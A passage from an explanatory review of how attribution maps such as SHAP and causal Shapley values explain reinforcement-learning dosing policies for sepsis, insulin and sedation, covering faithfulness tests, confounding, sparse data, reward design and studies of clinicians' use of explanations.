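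The theorems extend this to networks with many inputs, under several conditions. The attribution method must be complete, meaning that contributions add up as they do here, and linear, meaning that the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The class of possible models must be flexible enough to bend as the second rule does, which neural networks are. The user must be asking about small changes near the patient, with a reference that lies further away, and must have only the attribution to go on.

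Under these conditions, no way of reading the attributions can guarantee better answers than guessing. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that SHAP plots of real networks are usually misleading. Many trained networks may behave more like the first rule, but a user can't tell from the plot whether a particular network does. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question first and then running the model on the relevant inputs. Here that takes one extra calculation, at a glucose of 230.

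### Impossible patients

Deletion tests have the same weakness as marginal Shapley values, which is that replacing a hidden input can create an impossible patient. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 120/80 and the software replaces the upper number with another patient's 70. The pressure between heartbeats is now higher than the pressure during them. Some inputs are also calculated from others, such as mean arterial pressure from the upper and lower values, so replacing one makes it inconsistent with the rest.

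When an input is replaced, a large change in the dose may mean that the input matters, or only that the altered patient is unlike any in the training data. A map can even earn a high comprehensiveness score by picking the inputs whose replacement makes the network least reliable.

Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, avoid replacement values. Their network, SHAPformer, forecasts electricity demand and prices, where carelessly sampled replacements produce 30 °C days in winter or a Monday midnight followed by Friday noon. They divide the inputs into groups, such as one day of past demand or the whole temperature curve. During training, each group has a 50% chance of being hidden in each example, so the network learns to forecast from the rest. To hide a group, the researchers set its attention scores to minus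 infinity. The softmax turns these into weights of exactly zero, so no information from the group gets through.

After training, the network can make a forecast from any subset of the groups. With 13 groups there are 8,192 subsets, few enough to run them all and calculate exact Shapley values for the groups. This took less than a second per forecast, compared with eight minutes for a standard sampling method on the demand data. The network's error was only about 1% higher than an ordinary transformer's for demand, and it was lower for prices. Training took about 13 times as long as the ordinary transformer's for demand and about twice as long for prices.

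The researchers also built artificial data so that they could calculate the correct Shapley values from the process that generated it. SHAPformer's average error was 0.016, compared with 0.049 for the best of the other SHAP methods. But the other methods explained a different network, the ordinary transformer, and the researchers judged all the methods against the patterns in the data. A method that accurately reported an unusual pattern in the ordinary transformer would have had a higher error as a result.

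Nobody appears to have built a dosing network this way yet. An insulin forecaster would suit the approach, because glucose history, meals and insulin make only three groups and eight subsets. But when insulin is hidden, such a network infers what it can about the insulin from the meals and the glucose curve, so its Shapley values are close to the conditional kind. In the earlier example, conditional values made active insulin appear to raise the dose, although the rule subtracted it. Hertel and colleagues argue that their explanations are true to both the model and the data. That may hold for their purposes, but a developer who wants to check whether the network gives insulin the correct sign would still need to change the insulin input and observe the output.

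*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar approach for existing policies. A second network receives states in which each hidden input is replaced with a value outside the normal range, and it learns the average probability that the policy would choose each action. The policy itself never has to process a state that no real patient could have, but the explanation depends on how well the second network has learned those averages.

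### How closely does a surrogate follow its policy?

Developers should calculate a surrogate's agreement with its policy separately for each dose, because a policy often chooses the same dose in most states. Suppose a policy gives no vasopressor in 80 of 100 states, a low dose in 15 and a high dose in 5. A surrogate tree matches all 80, 9 of the 15 and none of the 5, so a map of the tree can't explain any of the policy's high doses. Overall agreement is 89%, but the average of the three separate rates (100%, 60% and 0%) is 53%.

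If doses are continuous, a surrogate's average error has to be compared with typical doses, not with the full range. Lee and colleagues' sedative policy could recommend up to 1.5 micrograms per kilogram per hour, but its average recommendation was about 0.1. An average error of 0.05 would be 3% of the range but half of the average recommendation.

Some disagreements also matter more than others. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a decision-tree surrogate by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) that gives more weight in training to states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. An evaluation can use the same weights. In sepsis, however, the estimates of lost reward come from Q-values that may be wrong.

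Developers should measure agreement between the policy and the tree on patients who were in neither model's training data. They also need to compare how the two models' doses respond when a single input changes. If the tree splits on lactate where the policy uses blood pressure, lowering the blood pressure alone would change the policy's dose but not the tree's.

### Running the tests on a dosing network

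A developer could apply all of this to an insulin pump policy like that of Emerson and colleagues. They would first choose the output, such as the dose or the preference for one dose over the next-best one, and write down what the map predicts before running anything.

The next step is to train several copies of the policy from different random starting weights and compare their maps for the same patients. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* (2026) shows that this is practical for glucose networks. It reports results from 750 networks, with six configurations and five seeds for each of 25 people with type 1 diabetes, and tests how the networks responded to doses. In the electricity study, the Temporal Fusion Transformer's importance scores varied between training runs by more than 5 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 to 1.8 for SHAPformer and less than 1 for SHAP on an ordinary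 transformer. Glucose studies have relied on the same kind of variable selection weights, so their rankings might also change with retraining.

*OmniTFT* (2026), which presents a forecaster for intensive care, repeated its SHAP calculations on one fixed network with new algorithm seeds, new reference patients and 2,000 resamplings of the patients. This measures noise in the calculation but can't show what a retrained network would do. Maps that differ between retrained networks may all be faithful, because the networks may work differently. In that case, a ranking describes one training run and is weak evidence about insulin treatment in general.

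The next test is to recompute the map after randomising the network's weights. If glucose still ranks first, its rank in the original map partly reflects how far the patient's glucose is from the map's reference value.

The developer would then change inputs in ways that a body could produce. Replacing the whole glucose curve with one from a similar patient avoids impossible jumps between readings. A simulator is better still, because it can produce a realistic patient who differs from the original almost only in insulin on board. If the simulated patient takes an extra bolus a few minutes before a decision, insulin on board rises at once, but glucose has not yet had time to fall. If the map shows insulin on board lowering the dose, the policy should now give less. The developer would repeat the test for the inputs that the map ranks lowest and for random ones, and would continue the simulation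 to see whether later doses also change as predicted.

No sepsis simulator is trustworthy enough for the last step. The developer can still swap related measurements together, recalculate scores such as SOFA from the new values, and check that the records include real patients with similar values.

The clinical studies described so far carried out only fragments of this programme:

| Study | What the researchers checked | What the check leaves open |
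|---|---|---|
| Khokhar and colleagues | Changed recent glucose and other inputs and reran the risk network | Any effect of insulin, which was not an input |
| Isaac and colleagues | Raised heart rate and breathing rate and reran the forecaster | Whether the attention weights rank the inputs correctly |
| Prendin and colleagues | Replayed meals in a simulator with the suggested doses | Whether the network had the wrong sign or ignored insulin |
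| Rodriguez-Almeida and colleagues | Retrained the forecaster after adding each input | What a single trained network relies on |
| Nanayakkara and colleagues | Shuffled each input and measured the change in Q-values | Whether the recommended dose changes |
| Abrar and colleagues | Compared maps from six stages of one training run with the organs each action helped | Whether changing the highlighted inputs changes the action |
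| Kumar and colleagues | Added random noise as an input to a tree model | The attention plot, which comes from another model |
| Abdul Rahman and colleagues | No test of the map in the main text | Whether the requested liver score affects the dose |

None of the checks in the table randomised a network's weights or compared maps from policies trained with different seeds. Both tests need only the training code and the original records.

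## Can a faithful map still give the wrong reason for a dose?

A map can pass every test in the previous section and still mislead a clinician about why a dose suits a patient. Those tests show which inputs the dose depends on, but not why. The policy may have learned a real effect of the drug, but it may also have learned how doctors choose whom to treat, or made a poor estimate where the records have gaps.

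### Sicker patients get more of the drug

Doctors usually give higher doses to sicker patients, and sicker patients die more often. In hospital records, high doses therefore go together with death even when the drug saves lives. Epidemiologists call this *confounding by indication*, because the reason for the treatment also affects the outcome. Here are invented numbers for 2,000 patients:

| Severity | Deaths on low dose | Deaths on high dose |
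|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 90 of 900 (10%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Severe | 50 of 100 (50%) | 360 of 900 (40%) |
| All patients | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 365 of 1,000 (36.5%) |

The high dose lowers mortality in both severity groups. Overall, though, patients on the high dose died more than twice as often, because 90% of them were severely ill.

A network that receives severity as an input can compare patients within each row and learn that the drug helps, while a network without it can learn only from the bottom row and will avoid the high dose. Real policies fall between these two cases because their inputs capture part of what doctors know. Raghu and colleagues acknowledge that factors missing from their sepsis inputs could be confounders, and Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can verify that the records contain every confounder.

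Confounding can also make a useless policy look good. Raghu and colleagues plotted mortality against the difference between the policy's dose and the doctor's. For moderately ill patients, mortality was lowest where the two agreed, which they took as a sign that the policy might be valid. Gottesman and colleagues made the same kind of plot for a learned policy, one that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. All three produced a U-shaped curve, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. For the policy that never treats, the difference is the dose the doctor gave, so the curve shows only that patients on higher doses die more often.

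SHAP plots can lead to the same mistake. Lee and colleagues concluded from their SHAP analysis that patients who also received propofol needed more dexmedetomidine. They suggested that these patients were sicker or harder to sedate, that the two drugs interact, or that extra dexmedetomidine offsets propofol's tendency to lower blood pressure. The last suggestion is odd, since dexmedetomidine can lower blood pressure too. The SHAP values are consistent with all of these explanations, even though they have different consequences for the next patient.

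### Low doses for the sickest patients

Giving the network a severity score doesn't help if the records contain no comparison to learn from. Suppose doctors had given every severely ill patient in the table the high dose. The network would still output a Q-value for a severely ill patient on the low dose, but it would have to extrapolate from other patients. With a reward of +15 for survival and −15 for death, and no discounting, the Q-values might be:

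| Patient | Low dose | High dose | Policy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill | 12 | 13.5 | High |
| Severely ill, complete data | 0 | 3 | High |
| Severely ill, no low doses in the data | 12 (a guess) | 3 | Low |

The guess of 12 is the value for moderately ill patients, carried over unchanged. Because of this guess, the policy gives the high dose to moderately ill patients and the low dose to severely ill ones. The preference for the high dose falls from +1.5 to −9, so a faithful map assigns −10.5 to severity. Anyone who tests the map by raising severity will see the dose drop, as the map implies. A clinician might look for a medical reason, perhaps that very sick patients tolerate the drug badly, when the only reason is missing data.

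Early sepsis policies behaved much like this. Raghu and colleagues found that their policy departed from doctors' practice when the SOFA organ-failure score was above 15. They attributed this to the small number of such records and suggested that clinicians might not want to rely on the policy for these patients. Gottesman and colleagues found that their policy tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, and traced the problem to the lack of very sick patients who had gone untreated. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) adds that a reward that penalises high SOFA scores makes aggressive treatment look worse, because the patients who receive it have high scores.

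Records from more hospitals will help if severe cases are merely scarce, but they will contain the same gap if doctors everywhere treat such patients aggressively.

Offline methods that lower the Q-values of unfamiliar doses can correct the recommendation without supplying the missing evidence. In the example, a penalty of 12 points would bring the guess down to 0. The policy would then choose the high dose, but only because doctors had always given it. Its map would nonetheless be identical to that of a policy trained on complete data.

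### How much data supports a recommended dose?

An attribution map looks the same whether thousands of similar patients received the recommended dose or none did. Researchers get a rough idea of the support for a whole policy from the *effective sample size* in off-policy evaluation. Importance sampling gives each recorded stay a weight $w$, and the usual formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

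Three stays with weights of 8, 1 and 1 have an effective size of 100/66, or about 1.5, because one stay dominates the average.

For Lee and colleagues' sedative policy, the effective sample size was 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions, or 0.13%. The confidence interval for the policy's estimated value ran from −3.2 to 1.2, extending below the worst possible reward of −1. On data from another country, the effective sample size was 8.00 out of 274. The policy's interval on that data was entirely above the doctors' interval, and Lee and colleagues list this as a strength of the study despite the small effective sample.

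Gottesman and colleagues counted the patients whose weight was not zero and found an average of 25 out of 3,855. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 decisions instead of 13. Even a policy that always gave doctors' most common treatment in each state matched only 167 patients. One evaluation method ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others, because the only patients who matched it were well enough to need neither fluids nor vasopressors.

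The effective sample can be tiny even when the individual recommended doses are not unusual. Lee and colleagues' data contain about 17 decisions per admission. If the policy and the doctors agreed on 68% of decisions, independently each time, only about 0.14% of admissions would match from start to finish. To judge how well the data support one dose, a clinician needs to know how many similar patients received that dose at a similar point.

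Sparse data can also make the recommendations themselves unstable. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters and learned a sepsis policy from them. They repeated the clustering four times from different random starting points, and the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. Even a perfect map of one of these policies would therefore mostly explain choices that depended on the clustering's random starting point.

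The problem persists. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a trade-off between imitating doctors, which stays close to the evidence but does not account for outcomes, and maximising value, which tends toward treatments that cannot be verified from the records.

### The reward and the rejected doses

An attribution map lists inputs. It doesn't show what the designers rewarded, what the policy predicts will happen, or how close the other doses came. Suppose two invented policies can give a patient with low blood pressure and high lactate 0, 1 or 2 units of a vasopressor:

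| Dose | Chance that pressure reaches target in four hours | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 20% | 60% |
| 1 unit | 60% | 72% |
| 2 units | 90% | 70% |

Suppose a policy rewarded for reaching the pressure target gives a patient 2 units, and a policy rewarded for survival gives the same patient 1. Both give the reference patient none. Under each policy, blood pressure accounts for three quarters of the difference from the reference dose and lactate for the rest. Their contributions are then +1.5 and +0.5 for the first policy, and +0.75 and +0.25 for the second. If the chart shows shares of the total, as some published charts do, the two maps are identical.

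Two real sepsis policies show how little the list of inputs reveals about the goal. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, rewarded only survival. Their later policy, the one described in the first section, used nearly the same inputs, the same 25 dose combinations and the same number of patients, but added rewards for changes in SOFA and lactate:

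$$r = -0.025\,[\text{SOFA unchanged and above 0}] - 0.125\,\Delta\text{SOFA} - 2\tanh(\Delta\text{lactate})$$

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A one-point rise in SOFA lowers the reward by 0.125, while a one-unit rise in lactate lowers it by 1.52, about twelve times as much.

The tanh function limits the reward or penalty for large changes, so a policy can gain reward when lactate rises quickly and then falls back more slowly. If lactate rises by two units in one step and falls by one unit in each of the next two, the policy loses 1.93 and gains 3.05. Lactate is back where it started, but the policy is 1.12 ahead before discounting. Riachi and colleagues note that these intermediate rewards do not have the mathematical form that would guarantee the same best policy as rewarding survival alone. A map could show that lactate affects the dose, but a reader would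 need the reward formula to discover this problem.

A policy's choices also depend on which treatments are available to it. When Gottesman and colleagues let a policy decide only whether to put patients on a breathing tube, it did so noticeably more often than doctors. The policy had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and intubation was the only treatment it could choose. The overuse disappeared once it could also choose fluids and vasopressors. A map of the restricted policy could correctly highlight signs of serious illness without showing that the policy had no other treatment to choose.

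Some displays do show the alternatives. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis (2021)* presents a policy with 30 dose combinations, marking the ranges it accepts in green and those it rejects in red.

Developers can also recover part of the missing information by splitting the Q-value according to the reward. For Raghu and colleagues' later policy, this would give

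$$Q = Q_{\text{survival}} + Q_{\text{SOFA}} + Q_{\text{lactate}}$$

Suppose the high vasopressor dose scores 0.7 higher than the low one, with −0.3 from survival, +0.1 from SOFA and +0.9 from lactate. A doctor would learn that the policy prefers the high dose for its effect on lactate, despite predicting slightly worse survival. SHAP can then divide each part among the inputs, and these attributions add up to the attribution for the whole preference.

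The three parts add up correctly only if they all predict what happens under the same final policy, rather than under three policies that each pursue one goal. Any confounding in the records also carries over to the parts. If the network wrongly associates high doses with death, the error will appear under "survival".

### When the reward measures how sick the patient was

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied a policy that appeared to outperform doctors partly because of how severity entered the reward. The data came from 44,894 stroke patients in a registry of 20 South Korean hospitals. The policy chose among six treatment strategies, which differed in their clot-preventing drugs and in whether they included a cholesterol-lowering statin. Its main reward was low disability three months later. The estimated advantage over doctors was 0.0101, with a p-value of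 0.0002.

Rhee then trained a separate model to predict each patient's disability from information that excluded treatments, and based the reward only on the difference between the predicted and actual scores. On the disability scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 6 (worst), the reward was positive if a patient predicted to score 4 ended up at 3. Applying the same correction to a penalty for early deterioration reduced the advantage to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). With disability measured after one year, a similar correction reduced the advantage from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

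This correction subtracts the same amount from every treatment's reward for a given patient, so it would leave the policy's advantage over doctors unchanged if the value estimates were accurate. The drop therefore suggests that the original estimate counted differences in severity as a benefit of treatment. The comparison is imperfect because the corrected reward also leaves out separate terms for death and good recovery. Rhee also estimates that the correction may remove up to 27% of any real benefit. Even the original advantage was only about 0.06 points on the disability scale.

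The original result had scored as very robust on a standard sensitivity check. That check measures how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain the result away, but here the problem came from severity, which the registry had recorded. An input map could not have exposed the problem either, because it explains the policy's choices, not the estimate of how much those choices help.

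### Inputs that stand in for something unrecorded

Doctors order tests when they are worried, so the existence of a result carries information even before anyone reads it. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 anaesthesia patients. Patients in a high-risk class had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as the healthiest patients, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* also warns that doctors often order tests because they suspect something, and that the pattern of missing values can reveal the clinical context.

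Suppose a doctor notices cold, mottled skin, suspects shock and orders a lactate test. The database records the test but not the skin's appearance. A vasopressor policy with an input for "hours since last lactate" could learn to raise the dose after a recent test. A faithful map would highlight that input, although the medical reason is what the doctor saw at the bedside. If the hospital then began testing everyone's lactate every four hours, the policy would raise doses for patients who were no sicker than before.

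A developer can check for this by replacing a missing lactate with a normal result. If the dose goes up, the policy is responding to the test being ordered, since a normal result is no reason for more vasopressor. Filling in missing values before training, as Raghu and colleagues did in their earlier study, makes the signal less obvious but may not remove it. The cancer model also fills in missing values, and its developers say information about which tests were done remains partly accessible.

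Checking input names alone cannot rule out such substitutes. Rhee excluded treatments from the 743 inputs of the model that predicted disability, then used SHAP to confirm that no treatment appeared among the top 20. None could have appeared after that exclusion, and the check doesn't show whether another input, such as a medical condition that nearly always leads to a certain drug, carries the same information.

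Riachi and colleagues describe a further risk if a policy also decides which tests to order. The policy might avoid blood tests that could reveal a worsening infection, because bad results reduce its reward.

### Patients with opposite effects

A policy can also learn an average effect that fits few of its patients. Suppose extra fluid raises survival by 4 percentage points in 90% of patients but lowers it by 16 points in the 10% with a weak heart. The average effect is +2 points. If heart function isn't an input, the network learns this average and recommends extra fluid for everyone. Its map might correctly attribute the recommendation to low blood pressure, but it can't show a weak heart as a reason to withhold fluid.

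Luo (2025), in *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, therefore recommends evaluating sepsis policies separately in each patient group. But subgroup results can also mislead. In Rhee's study, the policy's apparent advantage was larger at hospitals where doctors agreed with it less often, with a correlation of −0.495. After the correction for severity, the correlation was −0.026. A difference between mild and severe strokes persisted, with estimated treatment effects 4.6 times as large in severe cases, but Rhee presents this only as a hypothesis to test in a trial.

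### What causal Shapley values add

One response to these problems is to build medical knowledge into the attribution. In *Causal Shapley Values*, the model's output when only the inputs in $S$ are known is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right]$$

The *do* means that someone sets those inputs to the patient's values, and the other inputs then change as they would in the real world. A *causal graph*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, determines which of the other inputs change.

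The invented insulin rule from earlier, 0.02 × (glucose − 120) − 0.5 × insulin on board, shows the difference. The patient again has a glucose of 220 mg/dL and 2 units on board, while the average patient has a glucose of 160 and 1 unit on board. Suppose each extra unit on board has already lowered glucose by 20 mg/dL. Setting insulin on board to 2 lowers the expected glucose from 160 to 140, but setting glucose to 220 leaves insulin on board at 1.

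An analyst might instead draw the arrow from glucose to insulin, because people inject when their glucose is high, and expect 2 units on board at a glucose of 220. The same rule and patient now have four explanations:

| Shapley version | Glucose | Insulin on board |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | +1.2 | −0.5 |
| Conditional | +0.65 | +0.05 |
| Causal, insulin lowers glucose | +1.4 | −0.7 |
| Causal, glucose leads to insulin | +0.95 | −0.25 |

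In the third row, the −0.7 is the sum of a direct effect of −0.5, from the insulin term in the rule, and an indirect effect of −0.2, through glucose. Separating the two is useful because marginal values can show only direct effects. But the last two rows differ only in the direction of the arrow between insulin and glucose, and in diabetes each affects the other. High glucose prompts an injection, which later lowers glucose, so a proper graph needs separate nodes for insulin and glucose at each point in time.

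*Causal Shapley Values* says that expecting a fully specified causal model is hardly realistic. Its practical version needs only a rough causal order of the inputs, plus a judgement about whether inputs at the same level share a hidden cause or influence each other. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference (2025)* assumes a known causal graph and warns that its results are sensitive to mistakes in that graph. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value (2026)* uses a graph to restrict the order in which inputs can enter the calculation, and its attributions changed when a more detailed graph replaced a coarse one.

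*Causal SHAP (2025)* tries to learn the causal graph from data. For hospital records, this partly brings back the original problem because, as *cc-Shapley* points out, observations alone generally can't show what causes what.

Researchers also disagree about how to use a graph once they have one. *Shapley Flow (2020)* assigns credit to the graph's arrows instead of the inputs, so a reader can see how much of insulin's effect on the dose passes through glucose. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention (2026)* argues that several methods, including the standard causal one, can assign credit against the true direction of cause and effect.

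Even with the right graph, a causal Shapley value explains only the policy's output. If a sepsis policy lowers the dose for the sickest patients because of a gap in the data, the causal Shapley value will still attribute the lower dose to severity. The graph describes how the patient's measurements affect one another, so it doesn't correct what the policy has learned about the drug.

*cc-Shapley* measures how inputs relate to the real outcome. In the diabetes test mentioned earlier, it gives the meal an importance of zero. This is correct about the disease but would misdescribe a good diagnostic model, which uses the meal.

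### Description without a causal claim

The marginal values that Janzing and colleagues prefer need no medical causal graph, because changing the glucose value in the software does not change the patient's blood. These values describe how the dose responds to each input, not what glucose or insulin does in the body.

Gottesman and colleagues recommend using this kind of description to check which inputs most affect a recommendation and whether it changes as expected when those inputs change. If a policy relies on a clinically irrelevant input, that is a sign of a mistake. They also suggest looking for the inputs that predict disagreement between the policy and the doctor. Rhee did this for the stroke policy and found that 57% of disagreements involved whether to prescribe a statin as well, and that a history of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, was the strongest predictor. This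 gives a stroke specialist a specific decision to examine.

The approach works best when the mistake looks wrong. A map in which severity lowers the vasopressor dose would make most intensive care doctors suspicious, and they could then check how many severely ill patients in the records had received a low dose. In the earlier example, where the policy is penalized for unfamiliar doses, the map would look reasonable and nobody would have a reason to check, even though no severely ill patients in the records had received a low dose.

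## Do these explanations help clinicians judge a recommended dose?

Researchers have studied how explanations affect clinicians by showing them recommended treatments with and without explanations. They have measured four outcomes: what clinicians say about their trust in the advice and their own confidence, how closely they follow the advice, whether they reject bad advice, and whether they choose better treatments. Researchers usually judge the last of these against an expert panel because nobody knows the correct dose. An explanation can increase clinicians' stated trust and their agreement with the advice without changing whether they reject bad advice or choose better treatments.

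### What doctors say and what they prescribe

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose fluid and vasopressor doses for patients with sepsis. Each doctor made 16 decisions, the first four for practice. For some patients, the doctors saw only the medical data. For others, they also saw the doses that earlier doctors had given to similar patients, a dose recommended by the AI Clinician, or that recommendation with an explanation. The table shows how much each addition changed the average prescription compared with the data alone.

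| Added information | Shift in fluids (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Seeing the AI dose significantly changed what doctors prescribed, but adding the explanation had no measurable further effect. Doctors spent about as long on a case with the explanation (83 seconds) as without it (79 seconds). They rated its usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and these ratings did not predict how closely they followed the explained doses. The experiment had no standard for judging doses, so it can't show whether the changed prescriptions were better.

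The explanation was weak. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups, and the explanation listed the five inputs on which the patient was closest to the group's average. This helps explain why the policy put the patient in that group, but not why it recommends that dose for the group. Several doctors said the listed inputs did not seem physiologically plausible.

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, retrained the same kind of policy and observed 24 intensive care clinicians as they thought aloud about four sepsis patients. The clinicians treated the first patient without advice and saw a plain recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw a SHAP chart, and for the fourth, a chart comparing five treatments. On a seven-point scale, they rated the advice with the SHAP chart 0.83 points more useful than the plain recommendation, and they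 rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But every clinician saw the four conditions in the same order, so growing familiarity with the tool may explain part of the increase.

The clinicians' decisions hardly changed. In each version with advice, they matched the recommendation for both drugs in about 42% of decisions (about 10 of 24), compared with 33% (about 8 of 24) when they had not seen it.

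Counting how often clinicians agreed with the advice misses much of what the recordings show. Twelve clinicians adopted or changed parts of the recommendation, for example by accepting the fluids but delaying the vasopressor. Seven ignored it, three either accepted or rejected it as a whole, and two always followed at least part of it. One participant rejected a recommendation because the SHAP chart listed low blood urea nitrogen, and they could not see why this would favour fluids over vasopressors. But the chart explained only which group the patient belonged to, so it could not have shown them why.

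Other studies measure only what clinicians say. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, a study of a heart-rhythm model, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report "increases trust". Nagendran and colleagues' results suggest that such answers poorly predict what doctors would do with the advice.

### Can doctors spot a bad recommendation?

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients, and made a third of the simulated recommendations deliberately wrong. Some recommendations came with a placebo explanation, which said only that the advice was based on diagnostic codes. Others came with four features of the patient's history or with prescribing rules, such as preferring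 sedating drugs for people with insomnia. The study graded the clinicians' choices using scores that five experts had given every drug, and a perfect set of choices would earn 1.

| Explanation | Score with correct advice | Score with incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Patient features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Without any advice, the clinicians scored 0.357. The researchers found that the clinicians did significantly worse than this only when wrong advice came with patient features, the explanation most like an attribution map. The features clearly did not protect them from the wrong advice, but this doesn't establish that the features made it more harmful, because the confidence intervals for wrong advice with features and wrong advice without any explanation overlap widely.

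Clinicians also failed to benefit from good advice. The simulated system would have scored 0.667 on its own, but clinicians who saw its recommendations averaged 0.356, almost the same as without them. Their confidence was about the same whether the advice was right or wrong.

Physicians were much better at rejecting bad advice in a simulated intensive care room. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 physicians to treat six sepsis patients in a room with a patient mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician prescribed fluids and a vasopressor, saw an invented AI recommendation and could then change the doses. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were extreme, such as a steep rise in vasopressors for a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

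The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, and 29% of the safe ones. For 92% of the unsafe ones, they either said they would stop the recommendation or asked for a second opinion. The nurse then followed a script to argue for one unsafe recommendation with each physician. This persuaded two of the 38 physicians, both junior, to let it go ahead.

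This can't be attributed to the explanations, because every recommendation came with the same four types: a description of the gap between Q-values, the predicted change in mortality, the five most important inputs, and the three most influential training cases. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed where 19 of the physicians looked. The physicians fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, and nearly all of the difference came from fixations on the recommended dose itself. Each explanation received about 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference too small to confirm with 19 physicians.

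The researchers also showed the same explanation for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so physicians had little reason to study it more closely when the dose was dangerous. A fairer test would pair each dose with the explanation the policy actually produces for it, and include a group that sees no explanation.

Extreme doses are also easier to catch than moderate errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with an AI suggestion that was sometimes wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. A vasopressor dose that is a third too high may resemble these errors more than those in the simulation.

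Doctors may not learn quickly from such mistakes either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians an AI system that wrongly divided fictional patients into those with high and low sensitivity to a treatment. All the patients responded equally well, but the physicians struggled to learn this from the results they saw, which contradicted the AI's classification.

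### Do the final doses improve?

The most direct evidence on dosing comes from insulin. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians set doses for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, first unaided, then with a recommended dose, and finally with the recommended dose and its explanation. A panel of three specialists provided the reference doses.

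| Help available | Average error (units) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI dose with explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Compared with no help, showing clinicians a recommended dose with an explanation significantly reduced their errors, while showing the dose alone did not. The researchers suggest that explanations may therefore sometimes be indispensable. But the difference between the explained and unexplained doses was not significant. The clinicians also saw the same patients under each condition, with the conditions in the same order and at least a week apart, so practice could account for part of the improvement. Accuracy improved mainly among junior clinicians, while confidence rose among both junior and senior clinicians.

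The rise in confidence is a concern because the researchers had adjusted the explanations to agree with experts. Their method extends Shapley values to pairs of inputs and estimates them with a regression, much as Kernel SHAP does. They added penalties to the regression for contributions that contradict medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had been cut from 6 units to 3, and glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the next dose. With the penalties, the explanation showed it raising the dose, although the network and its recommendation had not changed.

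The penalties raised the overlap between the explanation's ten top-ranked inputs and the experts' choices from 58.6% to 80.6%. This makes the explanations more plausible, but it could hide a real error. If the network had learned to give less insulin after such a rise in glucose, the original explanation would have been the faithful one.

The researchers also shuffled the explanations in ten cases without telling the clinicians. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior clinicians. So the clinicians did pay attention to the content, at least when it was wrong. But this experiment paired the AI's usual doses with false explanations. It did not test how clinicians respond to a bad dose with a faithful explanation, which a hospital also needs to know.

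Physicians can sometimes improve on bad advice without any attribution map. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians up to six difficult cases each. Five experts had rated every possible treatment. Physicians chose one of the top-rated treatments in 47.1% of decisions without advice, 56.3% with a single recommendation, 47.9% with a list of options to consider and 42.9% with a list of options to avoid. None of the three formats differed significantly from no advice, although physicians did better with the single recommendation than with the list of options to avoid.

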